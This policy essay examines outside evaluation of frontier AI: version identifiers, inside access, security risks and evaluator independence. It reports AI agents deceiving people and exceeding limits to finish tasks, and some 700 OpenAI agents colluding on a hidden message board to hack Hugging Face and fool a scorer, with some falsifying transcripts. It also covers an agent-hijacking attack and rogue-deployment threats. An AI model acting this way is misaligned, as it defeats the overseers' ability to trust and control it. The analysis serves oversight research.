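
A useful identifier would change whenever the system does. The name "GPT-4o" is too coarse, since it covered at least six versions in a year. A company could attach a code to each reply that covers the weights, numerical precision, hidden instructions, filters and serving software. It wouldn't have to reveal the instructions, only that they had changed. If such a code had also identified the configuration of the server that replied, an evaluator could have separated the misrouted Sonnet 4 replies from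 the rest and compared the two groups.

The evaluator would have to trust the code, unless it came from a secure enclave like the one Trask and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on this type of hardware. With 64 requests running at once, the model's output in tokens per second fell by less than 3%. They didn't test a model as large as those that leading developers serve.

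Evaluators also need to be told what changed and when. Anthropic's engineers saw complaints rise on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change made that day. Outsiders had no list of changes, so it was even harder for them to make the connection.

Archived versions matter because a statistical test can show that a model has changed without showing whether it got worse. To find out, the evaluator has to ask the old and new versions the same new questions. Saved replies from the old version don't help with questions nobody thought to ask while it was running.

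Comparing versions takes many requests, so rate limits have to be high enough. Suppose an update reduces the frequency of the ibuprofen warning from 99% to 98%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 2,300 replies from each version. At 200 requests a day, collecting both sets would take more than three weeks. The terms of service also have to allow the testing. Stenstrom and colleagues withheld the name of a third host because its terms prohibit benchmarking.

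The last requirement is that the provider can't identify the test traffic, because otherwise it could serve the evaluator a better system than everyone else gets. To disguise their tests, evaluators can write new prompts, spread them over several ordinary accounts and mix them with everyday requests. This secrecy conflicts with the safe harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues, under which researchers would register their API keys and test plans in advance. To resolve the conflict, an outside body could hold the register and disclose an entry only after the company had flagged the account. Tests on a helpful-only model can't be disguised this way, because ordinary customers don't have access to one.

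### Cost and quick repairs

Providers can reasonably object that keeping every old version running is expensive, but this isn't a good argument against loading one when an evaluator asks for it. Storing a set of weights costs little, while keeping it ready to answer requests occupies hardware. A model that fills 470 gigabytes needs at least six chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whether or not anybody is using it. OpenAI must already have kept the earlier GPT-4o, since it restored that version for all of ChatGPT in about a day.

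Their objection about quick repairs is stronger. If OpenAI had needed to give a week's notice before editing its instructions, users would have had the flattering model for another week. A company that discovers a new way around its filters also has good reason to block it before describing it. Companies can still give evaluators what they need by publishing a notice when a change takes effect, and they can report that a filter changed without explaining which attack the change stops.

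Evaluators would need to monitor the service even if providers announced every deliberate change, because providers can't announce faults they don't know about. After their failures, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, and Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. Neither promise gives outside evaluators a version code, an archived model or a higher rate limit.

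## What evaluators have found from inside the companies, and the security risk

Outsiders could use a version code to identify which system they had tested, but not to learn how the company trained it or how its staff use unreleased models. AI companies have recently let a few evaluators investigate both. Their reports are the best evidence on whether the benefits of inside access outweigh its drawbacks, though in each case the evaluators had to take some of the company's statements on trust.

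### Government testers

UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has focused on national security since 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped its staff understand the product's design, and it later found the flaws by attacking the released version. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

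At first CAISI thought OpenAI's protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI changed its conclusion because of further work by people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and they didn't need the weights or OpenAI's internal records. UK AISI's finding about token budgets also depended more on resources than on inside information. Both cases support giving skilled testers early access and generous limits, but they are little help in deciding whether evaluators need to work in the company's offices. OpenAI also chose which of CAISI's findings to present as examples, so readers can't tell from its account how often such testing misses something.

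### Four companies in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with full reasoning text, and shared nonpublic information about how they used and monitored those models. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

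METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found under each:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious action by an agent to gain long-term power.
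- **Opportunity.** The companies' safeguards caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Inside information clearly mattered to one step of this argument. METR used details of the models' design to establish that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which makes reading the reasoning text a much more useful safeguard. METR also measured how models performed without reasoning text. An API tester might be able to do the same, but poor scores alone would not have established that the limit was built in. METR says the depth of its access allowed it to bound the risk without the caveats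 its earlier projects had needed. The access was valuable because it reduced METR's uncertainty, but nobody knows whether a team without it would have reached a different conclusion.

METR had to rely on the companies' own statements for some facts, including that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning text to look legible. Any company could have left the exercise without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

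More access to a model doesn't always produce a more certain result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the full reasoning text, all through an API. As with GPT-5.4, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood, in a separate review, found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents and had not verified the company's repairs when they published.

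### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the most detailed public example of inside access to a single event. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed anything. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.

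OpenAI had been giving agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

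An API tester could have discovered almost none of this, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed on 5 August that agents had worked together through a message board. The investigators added their own analysis of the agents' reasoning and an estimate of how complete the records were.

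The case also shows how the choice of data can affect an investigation. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. To check what was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

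Between visits, Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their report. After four days on site, they still misunderstood how the agents were coordinating. For example, they thought a recurring name on the board referred to a phase of a joint project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had done much to organise the others.

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. If they averaged one million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model also used for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two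 sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, the analysis agent did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive.

The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Mother Jones took the reliance on AI as a sign that the study was incomplete. That is fair, but without AI most of the material would have gone unread in the six days they had. The message count is probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which required many more judgements about what long passages meant.

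The investigators also faced limits unrelated to the amount of data. They could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the damage to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for answers to those questions.

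### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI signed agreements for its four pilots on 16 November 2026. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, a research laboratory that will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Some of the agreements' terms differ widely, and others are not public in any detail.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
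|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring training runs, finding the causes of bad behaviour and improving alignment |
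| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks; a further eight or so intended for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Access | Selected public and unreleased models, versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Relevant versions of the model, samples of its work in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | Selected public and unreleased models, alignment tests and results, and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further |
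| Contact with staff | Pre-approved staff; Apollo can ask to speak to others | Not reported | Pre-approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience for its findings |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings after redaction, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses, after redaction |

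Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI admits in its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. The assessment could still cover part of what the August investigation left out, because METR will be able to study behaviour during training and set its own priorities within the chosen run.

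Critics compare these terms with Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to NPR. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knows what outside investigators had to ask for, but the company later dismissed him and he has a dispute with it. Mikita Balesni, another dismissed safety researcher, said he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Mowshowitz, who quotes Balesni, adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

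OpenAI replies that access depends on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says this will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

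This reply works better for some pilots than for others. Transluce can judge whether a set of tests has gaps without reading the company's internal messages. But one of the claims Apollo will examine is that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. An exception might appear only in a message between two engineers, and Apollo would not know to ask for either engineer.

Even if an engineer told Apollo about such an exception, Apollo could not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. This would protect readers from false confidence but would not tell them about the exception. The pilots are serious research, but they fall clearly short of the pledge.

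### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what both companies promised. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 appear to be current, and it is working with three organisations at different stages.

METR's six staff have the deepest access, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design for fear of leaks, since these evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team works separately from METR's other researchers, who can't see its work even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

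SecureBio, which is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. The middle tier provides more information and lets evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

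The third organisation, Faculty, is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture and will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, but ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported in September that they were still working out the details.

Withholding the models' design is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it deprives evaluators of evidence they may need. METR used this type of information in its spring assessment to show that models had to write down long chains of reasoning. If a future Anthropic model could reason at length without writing its reasoning down, METR would need to know, because its case for relying on the reasoning text would no longer hold.

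### Which access creates which risk

Hurel and colleagues' paper offers a way to weigh such trade-offs by rating each type of access against eight kinds of harm, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities by a rival, and accidental exposure. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table below lists the high ratings alongside the controls the paper suggests for each harm.

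| Access | Harms rated high | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and replies | Getting past safeguards | Time-limited testing; agreed rules for disclosing attacks |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft; accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; workspaces that data can't leave; logs of each session |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation of the model; getting past safeguards; use as a weapon; access that outlasts the contract | Isolated fine-tuning; vetting; automatic expiry of logins |
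| Hidden instructions and settings | None | No high-rated harm, but secure handling reduces the medium risk of exposure |
| Training data | Reconstruction of capabilities; accidental exposure | Separate stores of information; access only to what the task needs; tools that detect data leaving |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling; a duty to report leaks |
| Connected tools and software | Access that outlasts the contract | Automatic expiry; checks when an evaluator leaves |
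| Servers and other computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the contract | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; automatic expiry |

Reading a model and changing it carry different risks. An evaluator who trains a probe on activations needs to read the model's internals, which could expose the weights. Someone who fine-tunes the model changes it, and could plant a hidden trigger or remove its safety training. Fine-tuning an isolated copy would keep those changes away from customers, but the copy would also need protection. Hurel and colleagues mention isolated fine-tuning as a control against people getting past safeguards. Their list of controls has no separate entry for manipulation, although they consider write access the riskiest type.

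The ratings come from a project supported by Google. They are expert judgements based on three workshops and consultations with 39 people in total, and the paper calls them "merely indicative". They don't measure how much risk an evaluator adds. For example, asking a model questions has a high rating for getting past safeguards, but millions of customers can already do that, so one more tester adds little risk. An evaluator with access to the weights could add more, because few people outside the company have that access. Even then, a developer should compare the risk from the evaluator with the risk from its own employees who hold the same permissions.

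### Leaks through evaluators

Hurel and colleagues cite no documented case in which a safety evaluator leaked a closed model or its developer's secrets. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta let those researchers have the weights themselves, whereas an embedded assessor can work on a company laptop, and an enclave lets someone run a test without holding the weights.

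In another case, a contractor helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use. Business Insider reported it in July 2025 and found no evidence of malicious use. The contractor was not evaluating the models, but an evaluator's staff could make the same mistake. Insiders can leak too, and Hurel and colleagues also cite a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing AI secrets.

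The lack of a known case is only modest reassurance, because companies disclose few security incidents and hardly any evaluators had deep access before 2026. CNA reports that companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, but it gives no example. This concern justifies precautions, particularly for weights and training methods, where a single leak could be irreversible. It is a weaker reason to refuse a supervised interview or access to old test results.

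The paper deliberately focuses more on harm that people cause or worsen than on models that misbehave on their own. Controls on evaluators' logins might not have stopped the OpenAI models that acted on real systems during tests at UK AISI and Irregular, so testers also need a secure place to run models.

### A test of what deeper access adds

Nobody designed these engagements to measure what inside access adds. Evaluators could measure it by recording their answer to each question, and their confidence in it, before every increase in access. Suppose Apollo had only API access and was 70% confident that models had never attempted subversion in internal use. It might become 80% confident after reading the company's documents, then find an attempt in a transcript. That would be strong evidence that access to transcripts is valuable. If the answers hardly changed after the first stage, companies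 would have a good argument for giving no further access.

A change of mind doesn't prove that the new answer is right, so some questions should be about past incidents that the company has investigated but not published, which would let someone score the answers. A second team should work on the same questions for the same number of hours without inside access. Otherwise, extra time could explain the improvement, as it might have in UK AISI's sandbagging game. The comparison should also record the cost of each type of access, since evaluators might learn more from a few interviews than from months with the weights.

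METR and Redwood already have material for a small version of this test. They wrote a report after each of their first two visits to OpenAI, and each later visit led them to revise it. If OpenAI agreed, they could publish a list of the claims that changed between versions, with confidential details removed. Readers could then see whether the wider data had corrected important conclusions or mostly added detail.

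## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it assesses?

An evaluator can depend on a company that doesn't pay it. METR takes no money from OpenAI or Anthropic, but either company could end METR's work inside it by withdrawing permission. Besides payment, independence depends on who selects the evaluator, who controls the method, who controls publication, what other business the two sides do together, and whether the company can retaliate.

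### How an honest evaluator's results can lean

Each of these can bias a result without anyone lying. Suppose five honest evaluators would estimate a chatbot's rate of dangerous advice at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%, because they ask different questions and grade the replies differently. If the company selects the evaluator whose past estimates were lowest, it can publish 1%, half the average of the five estimates.

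Payment can gradually bias an evaluator's work. An evaluator hoping for another contract can usually word an ambiguous result in several defensible ways, and may choose the mildest without noticing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that such interests can unconsciously affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. They also point to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating.

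A company can influence an evaluator's method by setting the timetable. SecureBio, the biosafety non-profit, agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model before release, and received four. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A report like that can be entirely accurate even though the evaluator never looked for some of the possible faults.

A company can also limit an evaluator's independence by controlling what the evaluator publishes. If the company removes ten of thirty findings as confidential, the other twenty may all be true and still give readers the wrong impression.

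Evaluators can also have commercial or personal ties to AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that they may have come from AI companies and still own shares they can't yet sell, or may later take jobs at companies they assessed.

Evaluators who fear losing access may avoid asking for a document that could embarrass the company. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors and head of the firm Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it "comes at a cost".

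### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing these arrangements changes what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to choose and pay an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it if they were caught filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price,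 many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. Researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
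4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

The researchers scored accuracy by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant and dividing it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

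| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

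Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new one. So the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They argue that the parts support one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could undermine the fixed fee by secretly paying the auditor extra. And if plants could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Some false reporting also continued under the new system, as the 39% and 14% in the table show.

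### What carries over to AI

Auditors in Gujarat falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, even though certification, rotation and penalties were already in place. Similar rules may therefore not be enough to keep AI auditors independent. Illinois, for instance, will set conditions on auditors' independence in its future audits, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

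The size of the improvement probably doesn't carry over. Many Gujarat auditors charged less for a report than the measurements would have cost, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results in this way. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them in the previous year. A bad report from a voluntary evaluator has no comparable legal consequence for an AI developer.

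Repeat checks are also harder in AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, but METR's revised estimate for GPT-5.4 suggests that two honest teams testing the same model may not. If evaluators' pay depended on matching a second team's results, they might copy its method. Repeat checks make more sense for narrow questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it says it ran.

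Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide. With so few, a random draw could easily give a developer an evaluator that lacked the right skills or was working for a rival.

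Unannounced checks carry over better to AI evaluation. Under both systems, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls just for that day. The repeat visits came without warning. A developer that can recognise an evaluator's account has a similar opportunity to prepare.

### METR's refusal of payment

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. It has raised money from other sources. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026).

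Developers therefore cannot put pressure on METR by withholding fees, but METR still needs access to their models. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

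METR has published unwelcome findings. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR also wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic's first draft, and recommended that they use the original.

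Anthropic didn't visibly punish METR for this. Five months later it gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. That is encouraging, but criticism of the argument in a report harms a company much less than a finding that delays a new model.

A company can influence evaluators even if they refuse payment, as the report on the Hugging Face breach shows. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that, apart from redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The concern may well have been justified, since a harsher report could have led to fewer future investigations. But it is still a reason to write a milder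 report, and readers know about it only because METR and Redwood were unusually candid.

### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic chose a different type of evaluator in September 2026 when it appointed Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's tools, under a partnership announced in December 2025. If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, it could damage a product that another part of Accenture was helping to promote. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the appointment didn't mention this potential conflict.

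Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company, while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie blame those fees for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to follow the same principle, which would stop them from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

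Nothing suggests that Faculty has softened a finding. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But to judge how serious the conflict is, readers would need to know how much Accenture earns from its other work with Anthropic, and whether anyone responsible for that work can influence Faculty's staff or budget.

The appointment also conflicts with conditions that evaluators set out in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Tom's Guide, the letter argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. It also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

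Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted a more detailed standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and calls for evaluators to disclose the terms they worked under and any conflicts of interest. NPR reports that, according to the standard, an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times as many as SecureBio received. Kalkar and colleagues add that anyone who directly owns shares in a company, or has an immediate family member who does, should not help evaluate it.

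The rule on shares is clear and easy to apply, but it wouldn't deal with Accenture's joint business group or METR's need for access. AEF-1 also didn't get SecureBio more time, but it made the lack of time public, so readers of the Astra assessment can take it into account.

### Who controls the report

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people told Reuters in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control in private talks as recently as 5 October, because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. By 8 October, one person familiar with the matter said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that position.

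Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account described some of its discussions inaccurately, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions.

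These replies leave much of the problem unsolved. A new evaluator at Anthropic has to earn the freedom to publish, so it has a reason to make its first reports agreeable to the company. If OpenAI can redact confidential information, the evaluator's independence depends heavily on who decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing such information without the company's consent. Technology companies often use clauses like this, but in AI a trade secret can also be evidence about risk, as the design details in METR's spring assessment were.

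The talks also covered a proposal to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks but make the evaluator more dependent on a single company. Another proposal was to have company employees observe evaluators as they worked, which might discourage other staff from speaking freely.

The terms both companies have since published, for METR at Anthropic and for OpenAI's November pilots, are better than the Reuters report suggested.

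### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the outside investigators' technical contact.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

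Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers said in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

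OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it didn't say what they had done. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

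The two accounts may partly describe the same events. A conversation with METR could have been part of Korbak's job and still have included something that OpenAI's policy prohibited. OpenAI has published neither the policy nor the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whichever account is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. That is one side's report of private conversations. But an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information handling, and doesn't know what they did wrong, has good reason to say less to an evaluator, especially as California's whistleblower rules don't cover such conversations.

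OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without discussing the three cases. It could publish the rules on what employees may tell evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone for following them. Anthropic already encourages its staff to talk openly to METR.

### Who can punish an unwelcome finding

Different ways of funding evaluators give different people the power to punish them.

| Funding | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can punish an unwelcome finding, and how |
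|---|---|---|
| The developer pays, as with Faculty | The developer | The developer, by ending the contract, the access or other business |
| Philanthropy, as with METR | The evaluator and developer agree to work together | The developer, by ending access; donors, by withdrawing support |
| A voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers, by ending contributions or access; the fund, by offering no more work |
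| A compulsory levy | A separate fund administrator | The administrator, by offering no more work; legislators, by changing the law |
| The state, as with UK AISI | The government | Politicians, by cutting the budget; the developer, by ending access where it is voluntary |

Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent.

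Philanthropic funding means evaluators don't have to rely on the companies for income, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. It can also leave the field run by people with similar views. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about AI risk with developers' staff, which could create an ideological "monoculture". Changing the funder wouldn't solve that problem unless the new money also paid for people from outside those circles.

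Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

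Under this plan, a single company couldn't easily punish a particular evaluator, but it could leave the fund. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, and trustees must agree before anyone can end a member's contract. This makes it hard for Meta to punish the board for a particular decision, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

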